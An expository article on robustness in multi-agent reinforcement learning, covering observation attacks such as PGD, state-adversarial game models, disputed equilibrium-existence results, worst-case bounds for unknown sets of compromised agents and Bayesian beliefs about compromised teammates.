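# Robustness of multi-agent reinforcement learning when the number of perturbed agents is unknown and perturbations spread between agents

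## Robustness with one agent and with several

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns to act by trial and error. It observes its surroundings, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several agents in a shared environment, such as robots in a swarm, traffic lights at neighbouring junctions or units in a strategy game. Robustness is the degree to which trained agents keep performing well when conditions differ from those in training. Many studies examine altered observations, where a faulty sensor or an attacker gives an agent slightly wrong information about its surroundings. This problem has a standard formal model for a single agent. It is harder for a team because the number of agents receiving wrong information may be unknown,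 and an agent that acts on wrong information also changes what its teammates observe and the rewards they receive.

### A single agent with an altered observation

The usual model of a single agent's task is the Markov decision process. Zhou, Liu and Tang (2023), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, define it by a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, transition probabilities and a discount factor. In state *s* the agent takes action *a*; the environment then pays a reward and moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on *s* and *a*. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy π(*a* | *s*) is the agent's rule of behaviour: it gives the probability of each action in each state, and in current work it is usually a neural network. The value of a state under a policy is the discounted reward that the agent can expect from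 there on:

$$V_\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\dots \mid s_0=s\right]$$

The action-value *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the same quantity with the first action fixed at *a*.

Large tasks have too many states to calculate these values exactly, so many training methods learn an approximation, called the critic, alongside the policy, which is then called the actor. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this arrangement for teams, but the idea is the same for one agent. The critic, which is used only during training, estimates how much reward the actor's choices will bring, and training shifts the actor towards choices with higher estimates.

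Such policies turned out to be fragile. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) altered the inputs of policies trained with three different algorithms to play four Atari games. In many cases, changing each input by at most 0.001 cut the agent's performance by half or more. After conversion to ordinary 8-bit images, the altered screens were indistinguishable from the originals.

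Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, formally modelled such attacks as a state-adversarial Markov decision process. This model adds an adversary to the ordinary process and, for each state *s*, a set *B*(*s*) of false observations that the adversary may use. Typically *B*(*s*) contains everything within a distance ε of *s*, where ε is the perturbation limit. Distance is usually measured with the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single component. At each step, the adversary picks a false observation *ŝ* from *B*(*s*), where *s* is the true state, and the agent draws its action from π(· | *ŝ*). The reward and the next state depend on that action and on *s*.

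Suppose a drone hovers at 10 metres and ε is half a metre. The adversary can report an altitude of 10.5 metres, and the drone may descend in response. The adversary cannot move the drone directly, so it can do harm only by influencing the action the drone chooses.

If the policy is fixed, it is part of the adversary's environment, so the adversary faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the reward's sign reversed. The solution is the optimal adversary, which drives the value of every state as low as the limit allows. The defender has the harder task of finding the policy with the highest value against that policy's optimal adversary. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, recall the 2020 work's finding that, even with one agent, there may be no optimal policy among stationary policies, which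 apply the same rule at every step.

### Finding a bad alteration

Finding the optimal adversary takes a lot of computation, so most tests use projected gradient descent (PGD) to look for a harmful alteration one step at a time. The method comes from image classification, where the attacker knows the correct label and searches for a small change that makes the classifier miss it. A policy has no correct labels. *Gimitest* (2026), a paper on a tool for testing policies, describes how Huang and colleagues got around this. They assumed that the policy is optimal and treated its most probable action at the true observation as the label. The attacker then looks for a permitted observation that makes that action as improbable as possible.

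The gradient of the policy network gives the direction in which to move. In the form that Zhou and Liu (2022), in *RoMFAC*, use to train and test large teams, the search starts at the true state and repeats

$$\hat s_{u+1}=\mathrm{clip}\left(\hat s_u+\beta\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla L(\hat s_u,z)\right)$$

where *z* is the action serving as label, *L* is large when the policy gives *z* a low probability, β is the step size, and "clip" pulls the result back inside the perturbation limit whenever a step has left it. Ten steps are enough in their tests. An attacker needs to read the network to compute the gradient, which makes this a white-box attack. An older method, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of this kind. It is cheap, but *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes that later work showed it to underestimate the worst case.

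To test how close PGD comes to the worst case, Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran it on image classifiers from 100,000 random starting points around an example. The runs ended at similarly high losses, and the paper concludes that a model able to resist PGD should resist any attack that relies on first derivatives alone. This is a fairly strong argument for classifiers, but it covers only part of the problem for policies, because PGD maximises the change in the present action while the adversary wants to minimise reward over the whole episode. Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020), in *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a high rate of wrong actions does not make a policy fail unless those actions matter later. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative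 Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) accordingly classes PGD as a "greedy" attack, separate from attacks that learn over time which alterations do the most damage. The loss of reward under PGD is therefore a lower bound on what an adversary could cause, and a policy that withstands PGD may still fail against an attack that searches better.

### Models of several agents

With several agents in one environment, the next state and the rewards depend on all the agents' actions. The general model is the stochastic game, which has *n* agents, a shared state, a set of actions and a reward function for each agent, and transition probabilities that depend on the joint action (the list of all *n* actions). The agents may compete, cooperate or do some of both. As Zhou and colleagues point out, the environment is no longer Markovian from any one agent's perspective, because the same state and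 the same action by that agent can lead to a different next state when the other agents act differently.

Most work on cooperating teams uses a narrower model, the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). As Amato (2024) explains in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, each agent's own observations show it only part of the state, and the whole team receives one reward. Because a single observation reveals so little, an agent's local policy normally uses the whole history of its observations and actions. The joint policy is the collection of *n* local policies. Even without an adversary, finding the best joint policy has essentially doubly exponential worst-case complexity, according to Amato, compared with polynomial for an ordinary Markov decision process. The use of history also affects robustness, because a false observation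 stays in the agent's record and can affect its decisions after the perturbation has stopped.

The usual way to train such a team is centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, usually in a simulator, the algorithm may use any useful information, including the true state, every agent's observations and a centralised critic that estimates the value of the joint policy. During execution, each agent has only its own history. Amato remarks that, to his knowledge, nobody has formally defined the idea, and he counts as centralised any information that the agents will lack when they act. A perturbed agent in such a team has difficulty detecting the perturbation, because it no longer has the centralised critic and, unless the agents communicate, it cannot compare its observations with those of its teammates.

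### Perturbed observations, perturbed actions and Byzantine agents

Papers on robust teams use "attacked" and "adversarial" for agents in different conditions. An agent with a perturbed observation receives false input within ε, while its policy runs as trained. An agent with a perturbed action receives correct observations and chooses correctly, but the environment carries out a slightly different action. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) models this by replacing the action *a* with *a* + δ, where δ is no larger than ε. For example, a motor might deliver a little too much force. A Byzantine agent may do anything. In *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023), an attacker marks certain agents at the start of an episode, and from then on the adversary's actions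 replace the ones their policies would have chosen. A robot that moves at random after a hardware fault also counts as Byzantine. The word "compromised" can cover all of these conditions.

Resistance to Byzantine agents covers the milder conditions. Take a fixed set *C* of compromised agents. Whatever false observations an adversary shows them, they respond with some actions, and a Byzantine adversary in control of *C* could have ordered those same actions directly. It could equally have ordered *a* + δ. For any joint policy π, therefore,

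$$\min_{\text{Byzantine behaviour of }C}V_\pi(s)\;\le\;\min_{\text{observations of }C\text{ altered within }\varepsilon}V_\pi(s)$$

and the same holds with perturbed actions on the right. A team that is sure of a value of 15 against every Byzantine behaviour of *C* is sure of at least 15 when someone merely falsifies what *C* observes. The reverse does not follow. Nor do perturbed observations and perturbed actions cover each other: a tiny change of input can flip a choice from "attack" to "retreat", and a motor fault can produce a movement that no permitted false reading would bring about.

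The argument requires two conditions. The Byzantine adversary must know at least as much as the one that falsifies observations, or it could not always reproduce the same actions. The set *C* must also be the same for both adversaries, so a team that can withstand one Byzantine member has no guarantee against small sensor errors in every member.

Experiments support the asymmetry, at least when one agent is compromised. Li and colleagues trained a team only against a Byzantine teammate, and it remained robust when they altered one agent's observations, an attack not used in training. A competing method designed for uncertain observations withstood altered observations but failed against adversarial actions. These experiments illustrate the inequality but are not a substitute for it, because they tested only particular learned attackers.

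How overcautious the Byzantine assumption is depends on how much a false observation can change an agent's behavior, which is sometimes a great deal. Lin and colleagues compared two attacks on one unit in a team of five in a StarCraft II battle. Controlling the unit's actions directly lowered the team's reward of 20.00 by 10.65, and altering its observations lowered it by 10.62. The observation attack enlarged its steps until the unit took the desired action or the step size reached its maximum, so the alterations were not tiny. At that strength, perturbing the unit's observations was almost as harmful as making it Byzantine.

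The gap can be wide when ε is small. For example, if two robots must lift a table together and either may let go at any moment, the safest policy is never to lift it. But if the worst that can happen is a reading that is wrong by a centimetre, that policy gives up the task unnecessarily. Li and colleagues, who propose an alternative, criticise earlier methods on similar grounds. They argue that treating all the other agents as potential adversaries can produce overly conservative teams, though an attacker is unlikely to control everyone. In the extreme case where all *n* agents are Byzantine, their policies never run, so no policy is better than another and there is nothing to train. The choice of policy still matters a great deal if all *n* agents instead have slightly wrong observations.

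### What changes when there are several agents

Zhou and Liu name two challenges that a team faces and a single agent does not: "the total number of perturbed agents is unknown" and "perturbations on some agents can influence others". They state both in one sentence of their introduction and do not argue for them, but the reasons are visible in their formal model, which extends the state-adversarial process to a stochastic game. Let *m* be the number of perturbed agents, and number the agents so that these come first. (Zhou and Liu write *N* and *M* for *n* and *m*.) If *v*ⁱ(*s*) is the false state shown to agent *i*, the probability of a joint action is

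$$\prod_{i=1}^{m}\pi^i\!\left(a^i\mid v^i(s)\right)\;\prod_{i=m+1}^{n}\pi^i\!\left(a^i\mid s\right)$$

The first product covers the agents that act on false information, and the second covers those that act on true information. When *n* = *m* = 1, the second product disappears and the expression reduces to π(*a* | *v*(*s*)), the single-agent model.

The attacker knows the number of perturbed agents, *m*, and which agents they are, but the team knows neither. With one agent, *m* is either 0 or 1, so the team is only uncertain about whether that agent is perturbed. A policy with a worst-case guarantee for *m* = 1 is also covered at *m* = 0, because the adversary can always choose to report the truth. With *n* agents, *m* can be anything from 0 to *n*, and the number of possible sets of perturbed agents grows steeply with *n*. A method usually has to assume an upper limit *k*. A worst-case guarantee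 for *k* agents also covers every smaller number, but it no longer holds if *m* exceeds *k*, and setting *k* far above *m* makes the team more cautious than it needs to be.

Many experiments fix the number of perturbed agents in advance. Lin and colleagues choose one victim before play begins. Li and colleagues also allow one adversary per episode (*k* = 1), though they attack each agent in turn and do not tell the others which one it is. In *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, the attacks on observations target either one agent (*m* = 1) or all of them (*m* = *n*).

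The influence on other agents exists only in a team. With one agent, a false observation leads to a bad action and then to a worse state, but every decision and reward along the way is that agent's own. In a team, the agents in the second product observe the true state and may still act badly, since that state now includes a teammate behaving strangely. They can also lose reward in the same step, before they can react, because each reward depends on the joint action. Li and colleagues give an example from StarCraft II with a Byzantine agent. The hostile unit walks downwards, two teammates follow it out of the battle, and a third stays behind and faces three opponents, although the observations of all three teammates are unperturbed.

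Repeating a single-agent analysis for each of the *n* agents is not enough to analyse the team. The state-adversarial process takes the transition probabilities as given. For agent 1 in a team, those probabilities include the behaviour of agent 2, so perturbing agent 2 changes agent 1's environment even when agent 1's own observations are accurate. A proof that agent 1 tolerates errors of size ε in its input holds only while the other agents behave as the proof assumes. If perturbations affected only the agents they hit, the total harm would be the sum of *n* separate harms, and each could be bounded on its own. When perturbations spread, the harm also depends on how the agents' errors combine and on which agents the attacker has chosen, and the team does not know which agents those are.

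## Game models of perturbed observations and the solutions they have

Three papers extend the single-agent model of false observations to several agents, and they reach different conclusions about whether the agents always have a stable way to play. Zhou and Liu define a state-adversarial stochastic game. Han, Su and colleagues (2022), in *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?*, define a State-Adversarial Markov Game ("Markov game" is another name for a stochastic game). He, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Uncertainty*, define a Markov game with state perturbation adversaries. The six people who wrote the 2023 paper also worked on the 2022 one, but one of the two papers proves that a certain kind of equilibrium exists and the other proves that it may not.

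### Three versions of one game

All three models take the adversary and its set of permitted false states from the single-agent model and place them in a stochastic game. An unperturbed agent sees the whole true state, and policies depend only on the current observation. Both assumptions make the models simpler than a Dec-POMDP. He et al. also consider policies that use the last few observations and report that their theorems still hold.

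Zhou and Liu write their game as the tuple

$$\langle S,\;A^1,\dots,A^n,\;B^1,\dots,B^m,\;R^1,\dots,R^n,\;p,\;\gamma\rangle$$

where *S* is the set of states, *Aʲ* and *Rʲ* are the actions and the reward function of agent *j*, *p* gives the transition probabilities and *Bʲ* contains the false states that an adversary may show to agent *j*. Only the first *m* agents have such a set. Each perturbation *vʲ* is a deterministic function of the true state and does not change over time.

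Han et al. assign an adversary to each agent, give all agents one team reward, and let adversaries randomise. The set of states an adversary may show its agent always contains the true state, so the adversary can leave the observation unchanged. He et al. also assign one adversary to each agent, but they give each agent its own reward. They write the false state as *f*(*s*, *b*), where *b* is the adversary's action, and their existence theorem depends on the form of *f*.

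If the adversary's behaviour were fixed, no new model would be needed. Han and colleagues prove that their game then becomes a Dec-POMDP, because a fixed rule for false observations is just an inaccurate sensor. If the rule also maps states one-to-one onto other states, the game becomes an ordinary Markov game, because the adversary has only renamed the states and the agents can learn the new names. The difficulty arises when the adversary chooses its perturbation after seeing the team's policy.

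### The worst perturbation of a given policy

With a team reward, the worst perturbation is easy to define. Han and colleagues treat all the adversaries as one, whose action is the list of false states. As with a single agent, a fixed policy π then has an optimal adversary, which is the worst for the team from every state at once. The team's worst-case value is therefore

$$\bar V_\pi(s)=\min_{v}V_{\pi,v}(s)$$

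With separate rewards there is no single quantity to minimise. Zhou and Liu instead have each adversary minimise the value of its own agent while the other adversaries keep to their perturbations. They call a set of perturbations *v*\* that satisfies this for every perturbed agent the joint optimal adversarial perturbation. For agent *j* they define an operator that takes any estimate *V* of the agent's state values and returns a new one:

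$$(\mathcal L^jV)(s)=\min_{\hat s^j\in B^j}\sum_a\pi\!\left(a\mid s,\hat s^j,v_*^{-j}(s)\right)\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\left(R^j(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\right)$$

Here *v*\*⁻ʲ stands for the perturbations of the other agents. The operator selects the false state that does agent *j* the most harm now, counting later rewards at their estimated value. Zhou and Liu prove that the operator is a contraction, meaning that applying it to two different estimates brings them closer together. Applying it repeatedly to any starting estimate therefore leads to its only fixed point, which is agent *j*'s value under *v*\*.

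They conclude from this that the worst perturbation is unique, and therefore that their training loss converges, but neither step follows. The fixed point is a list of values, one per state, and several perturbations can produce the same values. Suppose each agent chooses between two actions by tossing a coin, whatever it observes. No perturbation affects such a team, so every perturbation is equally bad, even though the value is unique.

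The mistake has limited consequences because Zhou and Liu's training loss is the largest change in an agent's action that a permitted false state can cause, and this maximum has one value even if several false states attain it. The convergence claim has a different gap, since the contraction holds for a fixed policy but training changes the policy at every step.

Even the value is unique only when the other agents' perturbations are fixed. Suppose two guards each raise the alarm when they see an intruder, and the team receives a reward of 1 when an intruder is present and at least one guard raises the alarm. If both guards' adversaries show them the truth, neither adversary can lower the reward by changing its perturbation alone, because the other guard still raises the alarm. Showing both guards the truth therefore satisfies the definition of a joint optimal perturbation. Hiding the intruder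 from both also satisfies it, but reduces the reward to zero, and only this perturbation is the worst case under Han and colleagues' definition.

With separate rewards, a joint optimal perturbation may not exist. Suppose agent 1 earns a reward when the two agents' actions match, agent 2 earns one when they differ, and each agent's action copies the state it sees. Adversary 1 then wants the actions to differ, and adversary 2 wants them to match. For any pair of false states they choose, one adversary would do better by switching, and the model does not allow randomised perturbations. The contraction theorem takes *v*\* as given, so it does not rule this out.

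### A game with no best policy

The team's problem is harder. Han and colleagues prove that there may be no policy whose worst-case value is at least as high as every other policy's from every state. Their counterexample is a game with two agents, two actions and two states. In the "match" state, the team earns 1 if the agents choose the same action, and the game moves to the "differ" state. If they choose different actions, they earn nothing and the game stays in the match state. In the differ state, the team earns 1 and stays there if the agents choose different actions, but earns nothing and returns to the match state if they choose the same one. Each adversary may show its agent either state. The discount factor is 0.99, so earning 1 at every step gives a value of 100.

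| Team policy | Match state, no adversaries | Differ state, no adversaries | Match state, worst case | Differ state, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same action in the match state, different actions in the differ state | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Different actions always | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Same action always | 50.25 | 49.75 | 50.25 | 49.75 |
| Each agent chooses at random | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

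The first policy is perfect with accurate observations and worthless against adversaries that swap the two states. In the other rows the agents ignore their observations, so the adversaries have no influence. (To play "different actions always", one agent sticks to the first action and its partner to the second.)

No policy is at least as good as all of these from both states. Such a policy would need a worst-case value of 100 in the differ state, so the agents would have to choose different actions there whatever the adversaries showed them. The adversaries could show them the match state, so the agents would also have to choose different actions on seeing the match state. They would then earn nothing when the match state is real, while random play earns 50 there. A policy with a worst-case value of 100 in one state therefore has a worst-case value of 0 in the other.

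A team may also need to randomise. An ordinary Markov decision process always has an optimal policy that is deterministic, but here Han and colleagues find that each of the 16 deterministic policies does worse than random play from at least one of the two states.

### Whether an equilibrium exists

A Nash equilibrium is less demanding than an optimal policy, since each agent need only do as well as it can given what the others do. As Han and colleagues recount, Fink proved in 1964 that discounted Markov games with any number of players have one. The robust version counts the adversaries as players too. Writing π\* and *v*\* for the equilibrium policies and perturbations, it requires for every agent *i* and every state *s* that

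$$V^i_{\pi^i,\pi_*^{-i},v_*}(s)\;\le\;V^i_{\pi_*,v_*}(s)\;\le\;V^i_{\pi_*,v^i,v_*^{-i}}(s)$$

for any other policy πⁱ and any other perturbation *vⁱ*. The agent cannot gain by changing its policy alone, and its adversary cannot do more harm by changing its perturbation alone. Han and colleagues call this a robust total Nash equilibrium, and He and colleagues call it a robust equilibrium.

According to Han and colleagues, such an equilibrium does not always exist. Zhou and Liu likewise state that their game may have no Nash equilibrium under the joint optimal perturbation. He and colleagues claim that one does exist if five conditions hold:

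- rewards are bounded;
- the sets of states and actions are finite;
- rewards and transition probabilities do not change over time;
- for each true state, *f*(*s*, ·) is a bijection, so that each adversary action produces a different false state and every false state has an action that produces it;
- all agents share one reward.

The games without an equilibrium meet all five conditions, so the conditions do not reconcile these results. To prove non-existence, Han and colleagues use a variant of the match-and-differ game in which equal actions in the match state keep the game there and different actions move it on. This game is finite, with bounded rewards, fixed rules and one team reward. If each adversary's two actions are "leave the observation alone" and "swap it", *f* also meets the bijection condition. The two papers therefore contradict each other about this game.

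The claim that an equilibrium exists is right for this game. Han and colleagues argue that an equilibrium from the match state requires equal actions at every step, that one from the differ state requires different actions at every step, and that no policy can satisfy both. But random play by both agents is also an equilibrium. If one agent alone changes its policy, its partner's random choices still make the actions match half the time, so the value stays at 50 from both states. The adversaries cannot change the value either. The team earns only half of what it could with accurate observations, but random play satisfies every inequality in the definition.

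He and colleagues reach the same answer for a closely related game, in which the state changes only after the players have earned a reward. The game's value is 100 without adversaries and 50 at the robust equilibrium, where both the players and the adversaries randomise evenly. Their learning algorithm, which solves a game among all the agents and adversaries at every update, reached 49.99. The algorithm would be hard to use on a large team, because with ten agents and their adversaries, each with two actions, its tables would need more than ten million entries for every state.

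In general, though, an equilibrium need not exist, and a game with a single agent is enough to prove it. Suppose the state is either red or blue and never changes. The agent earns 1 at each step for naming the true colour, and an adversary may show it either colour. In the red state, the policy "always say red" is worth 100 whatever the adversary does. An equilibrium must therefore also be worth 100 in the red state, or the agent would switch to that policy. The adversary must also be unable to lower this value by changing its perturbation, so the agent has to say "red" whichever colour it sees. By the same argument for the blue state, it has to say "blue" whichever colour it sees. No policy does both, so there is no equilibrium. Adding agents whose actions have no effect extends the example to any number of agents.

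The red-and-blue game also meets all five conditions, so they cannot be sufficient as written. The bijection condition allows a deterministic adversary to leave red alone and swap blue, which shows the agent red in both cases, so it can no longer tell them apart. He and colleagues are therefore wrong to comment that the condition makes such an adversary permute the states. Requiring permutations would not secure an equilibrium either if adversaries could choose between "leave both" and "swap both" after seeing the policy, because the agent would still have to give the same answer to both colours. A fixed permutation does secure an equilibrium, since it only renames the states.

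The existence results therefore depend more on what a policy can respond to than on the number of agents or whether they share a reward. In an ordinary stochastic game, the players can work out an equilibrium for each state separately and combine them, because everyone knows which state they are in. When observations can be false, an agent that sees red must use the same response in every true state in which an adversary can show it red. If the best responses for those states differ, their equilibria conflict. This also happens with a single agent, consistent with the earlier finding by Zhang, Chen and colleagues that one agent may have no optimal stationary policy.

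A robust equilibrium, where one exists, only guarantees protection against one adversary changing its behavior at a time. The two guards and two truthful adversaries form a robust equilibrium because the guards already earn the maximum reward and neither adversary can lower it alone, but the two adversaries can reduce it to zero by acting together. He and colleagues chose an equilibrium over a worst-case maximum because agents may have different interests, but their existence proof requires a shared reward. When agents share a reward, the worst-case value can be used instead, and it covers adversaries that act together.

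### Averaging over the starting states

Han and colleagues avoid the conflict between states by weighting each state by its probability of being the first. What they call a robust agent policy maximises the average worst-case value:

$$\max_\pi\min_v\sum_{s_0}\Pr(s_0)\,V_{\pi,v}(s_0)$$

They prove that such a policy always exists when the sets of states and actions are finite. The average value changes continuously with the probabilities in π and *v*, because discounting makes distant rewards negligible. Its minimum over *v* is also continuous in π, and a continuous function on a closed and bounded set reaches its maximum. In the red-and-blue game with equal starting probabilities, for instance, the agent can guarantee 50 by guessing at random.

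However, the answer depends on the starting probabilities, sometimes abruptly. In the original match-and-differ game, the adversaries can always show both agents the same fixed state. The probability of matching actions is then the same in both true states, so the values from the two starting states add up to 100. If both starting states are equally likely, no policy can guarantee more than 50 on average. The last three policies in the table all reach 50, so the criterion does not distinguish between them.

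The criterion selects "different actions always" if the differ state is even slightly more likely than the match state, and "same action always" if it is slightly less likely. Han and colleagues describe the extreme case in which the game always starts in the differ state and "different actions always" is worth 100, but a probability of 51% is enough for the criterion to select it. The team then gains about one point on average over "same action always" but gets 0 instead of 50.25 whenever the game starts in the match state. A designer who has estimated the starting probabilities from a few hundred trial runs could easily misjudge which state is more likely. Random play, which is worth 50 from both states, might then be wiser, even though it gives up a point of average value.

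### What one more perturbed agent can cost

Zhou and Liu respond to the lack of an equilibrium differently. They leave open which policy is best and limit how much a given policy can lose. Their bound compares agent *j*'s value when *j* sees the truth and the other *m* − 1 agents are perturbed with its value when all *m* are perturbed:

$$\max_s\left\{V^j_{\pi\circ v_*^{-j}}(s)-V^j_{\pi\circ v_*}(s)\right\}\le\zeta\,\max_s\max_{\hat s^j\in B^j}D_{TV}\!\left(\pi(\cdot\mid s,\hat s^{-j}),\,\pi(\cdot\mid s,\hat s^j,\hat s^{-j})\right)$$

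$$\zeta=2\left(1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right)\max|R^j|$$

The notation π∘*v* means that the agents follow π while *v* perturbs their observations. *D*<sub>TV</sub> is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same outcome. Because the agents choose their actions independently and only agent *j*'s observation changes, the distance here is the change in agent *j*'s own action probabilities. False observations that hardly change the agent's actions have little effect on its reward, so the training method, RoMFAC, penalises the changes in action that false observations cause.

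The constant ζ is very large for typical discount factors. If γ = 0.99 and rewards lie between −1 and 1, ζ is about 19,800. Every value then lies between −100 and 100, so no perturbation can reduce a value by more than 200. The bound is tighter than this only if false observations change the agent's action probabilities by less than about 0.01, or about 0.11 with γ = 0.9. If a false state makes the agent switch from one action to another, the distance between its action probabilities is close to 1 and the bound gives no useful limit. The bound is therefore a reason to train agents to respond less to small changes of input, but it cannot be used to certify a policy that sometimes switches actions when its observations are perturbed.

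The bound also covers one agent's perturbation at a time, with the others' perturbations already in place, and does not limit the total loss from all *m*. When rewards are separate, the left side includes only agent *j*'s loss from its own false observations, so it excludes harm to a teammate whose observations are not perturbed.

### The perturbed agents are known in advance

The tuple in Zhou and Liu's model includes a set of false states for each of *m* particular agents, so changing *m* or the choice of agents gives a different game. With ten agents, there are 1,024 possible sets of perturbed agents, each with its own game. The theorems hold in every game, but the model cannot represent a team that does not know which one it is playing. Although Zhou and Liu name the unknown number of perturbed agents as a challenge in their introduction, their model treats each case separately and does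 not specify how a single policy should handle them all. They assume that every agent is under attack when they derive their training objective.

The match-and-differ game shows how much a team can gain from knowing which agents have adversaries. Suppose that only agent 1 has an adversary and the team knows it. Agent 1 can ignore its observation and always choose the first action, which leaves the adversary powerless. Agent 2 sees the true state, so it can choose the first action in the match state and the second action in the differ state. The team then earns 1 at every step, and its value is 100 from both states. This game has a best policy, unlike the version with two adversaries.

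If the adversary attacks agent 2 instead, the same policy has value 0 from both states, because swapping agent 2's observations makes every joint action wrong. A policy in which agent 2 always takes the same action and agent 1 adapts would have value 100. No single policy achieves 100 in both games, because both agents would have to ignore their observations, and they could not then match in one state and differ in the other.

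Han and colleagues' model can be used to avoid this problem, though they do not present it that way. Because every agent has an adversary, the upper limit *k* equals *n*, and a worst-case value for the full game is also a guarantee for any smaller set of perturbed agents. In the match-and-differ game with equally likely starting states, that guarantee is at most 50, while a team that knew which one of its agents was perturbed could guarantee 100. Knowing only the number of perturbed agents would not be enough to guarantee 100, because exactly one agent is perturbed in both of the games that require opposite policies.

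## What can be proved when the compromised agents are unknown

A team that does not know which of its agents are compromised needs a policy that works for every possible set of them. If at most *k* of *n* agents are compromised, the number of possible sets is

$$\binom{n}{0}+\binom{n}{1}+\dots+\binom{n}{k}$$

For ten agents and a limit of three, this is 1 + 10 + 45 + 120 = 176. For 64 agents and a limit of eight, it is about 5.1 billion.

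Checking a single set of compromised agents is feasible, at least in small problems, because an attacker facing fixed policies has an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. Li and colleagues use this reduction to prove that every fixed team has a worst-case Byzantine adversary. In the single-agent case, *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows that attacks on the victim's observations, actions, states or rewards all reduce to a Markov decision process, which the attacker can solve in polynomial time.

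The obstacle is the number of possible sets of compromised agents. A tester can skip sets of fewer than *k* agents, because a coalition of *k* Byzantine agents can copy a smaller one by letting some members act as trained. That leaves 120 sets in the small example and 4.4 billion in the large one. At one second per set, the large example would take 140 years, and training a strong attacker takes much longer than a second. Training a robust team is even harder, because the worst set can change whenever the team's policy changes. Some training methods avoid enumerating the sets. For example, the method in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* (2023) discourages agents from overreacting to one another. The theoretical results also avoid enumeration, but each requires its own assumptions about the attack.

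### A worst case up to a fixed limit

The most direct approach is to assume that at most *k* agents are compromised and prepare for the worst such set. *Defending Against Unknown Corrupted Agents* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2024) considers an attacker that takes full control of any subset of up to *k* agents at deployment. It defines an Adversarially Robust Nash Equilibrium (ARNEQ), in which the agents' policies account for this possible corruption, and proves that one exists in general-sum Markov games, where each agent may have its own reward.

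For a team with one shared reward, the quantity to protect is

$$W_k(\pi)=\min_{|C|\le k}\;\min_{\hat\pi_C}\;V_{\pi_{-C},\,\hat\pi_C}$$

where *C* is the compromised set, the adversary's policy for it is π̂<sub>*C*</sub>, the other agents follow π and *V* is the average value over starting states. In a finite game, some joint policy maximises *W<sub>k</sub>*, by the same continuity argument that Han and colleagues used for altered observations. Such a policy is stable in Nash's sense too, since no agent can improve on the maximum by changing its own policy. With separate rewards there is no single quantity to maximise, so the existence theorem of Nika and colleagues covers a harder case.

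Two methods compute the equilibrium. The first uses a model of the game and has been proved to converge under standard assumptions. The second, Adversarially Robust Training (ART), is meant for practical use. Each agent learns independently, with gradient steps that raise the agents' reward and opposing steps for the attacker that lower it. In the reported experiments, ART made agents more resilient in both cooperative and mixed cooperative-competitive environments. The convergence proof applies to the model-based method, so the support for ART is experimental.

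Preparing for more compromised agents can lower a team's reward when none are compromised. Suppose twelve robots watch a perimeter. The team chooses how many sections to cover, and its reward is the number of sections covered, or zero if any of them has no working robot. To withstand *k* compromised robots, the team must put *k* + 1 in each section, so it can cover twelve sections for *k* = 0, six for *k* = 1 and three for *k* = 3. A team prepared for three compromised robots covers only three sections even when every robot works, and its reward is still zero if four robots are compromised and all four are in the same section.

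The team could cover more sections by finding out which robots are compromised. If exactly one is faulty and the others identify it, the remaining eleven can cover eleven sections instead of six.

### Beliefs about each teammate

Li and colleagues let agents gather this information during an episode. Their model, the Bayesian Adversarial Robust Dec-POMDP (BARDec-POMDP), gives each agent a type for the episode: 0 if it is sound and 1 if an adversary controls it. Each agent holds a belief about the types, which it updates by Bayes' rule:

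$$p(\theta\mid H)=\frac{p(\theta)\,p(H\mid\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'}p(\theta')\,p(H\mid\theta')}$$

Here θ is the list of all agents' types, *H* is the history the agent has observed, and *p*(θ) is the agent's prior belief about θ.

For example, in a team of four, agent 1 is sound and initially assigns a 70% probability to no teammate being compromised and 10% to each of its three teammates being the compromised one. In the current situation, a sound agent attacks with 90% probability and a compromised agent with 20% probability. An agent that does not attack retreats. Agent 1 sees teammate 2 retreat and the other two attack.

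| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability of what agent 1 saw | Product | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody compromised | 0.7 | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 | 0.0567 | 45.3% |
| Teammate 2 compromised | 0.1 | 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.648 | 0.0648 | 51.8% |
| Teammate 3 compromised | 0.1 | 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.018 | 0.0018 | 1.4% |
| Teammate 4 compromised | 0.1 | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.018 | 0.0018 | 1.4% |

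One retreat raises the suspicion of teammate 2 from 10% to 52%, and a second identical step raises it to 90%.

Li and colleagues compare two solution concepts. In an *ex ante* equilibrium, the team maximises its expected worst-case value under the prior, whatever has happened since. In an *ex interim* equilibrium, it uses the current belief:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb E_{p(\theta\mid H)}\left[\min_{\hat\pi}V_\theta(s)\right]$$

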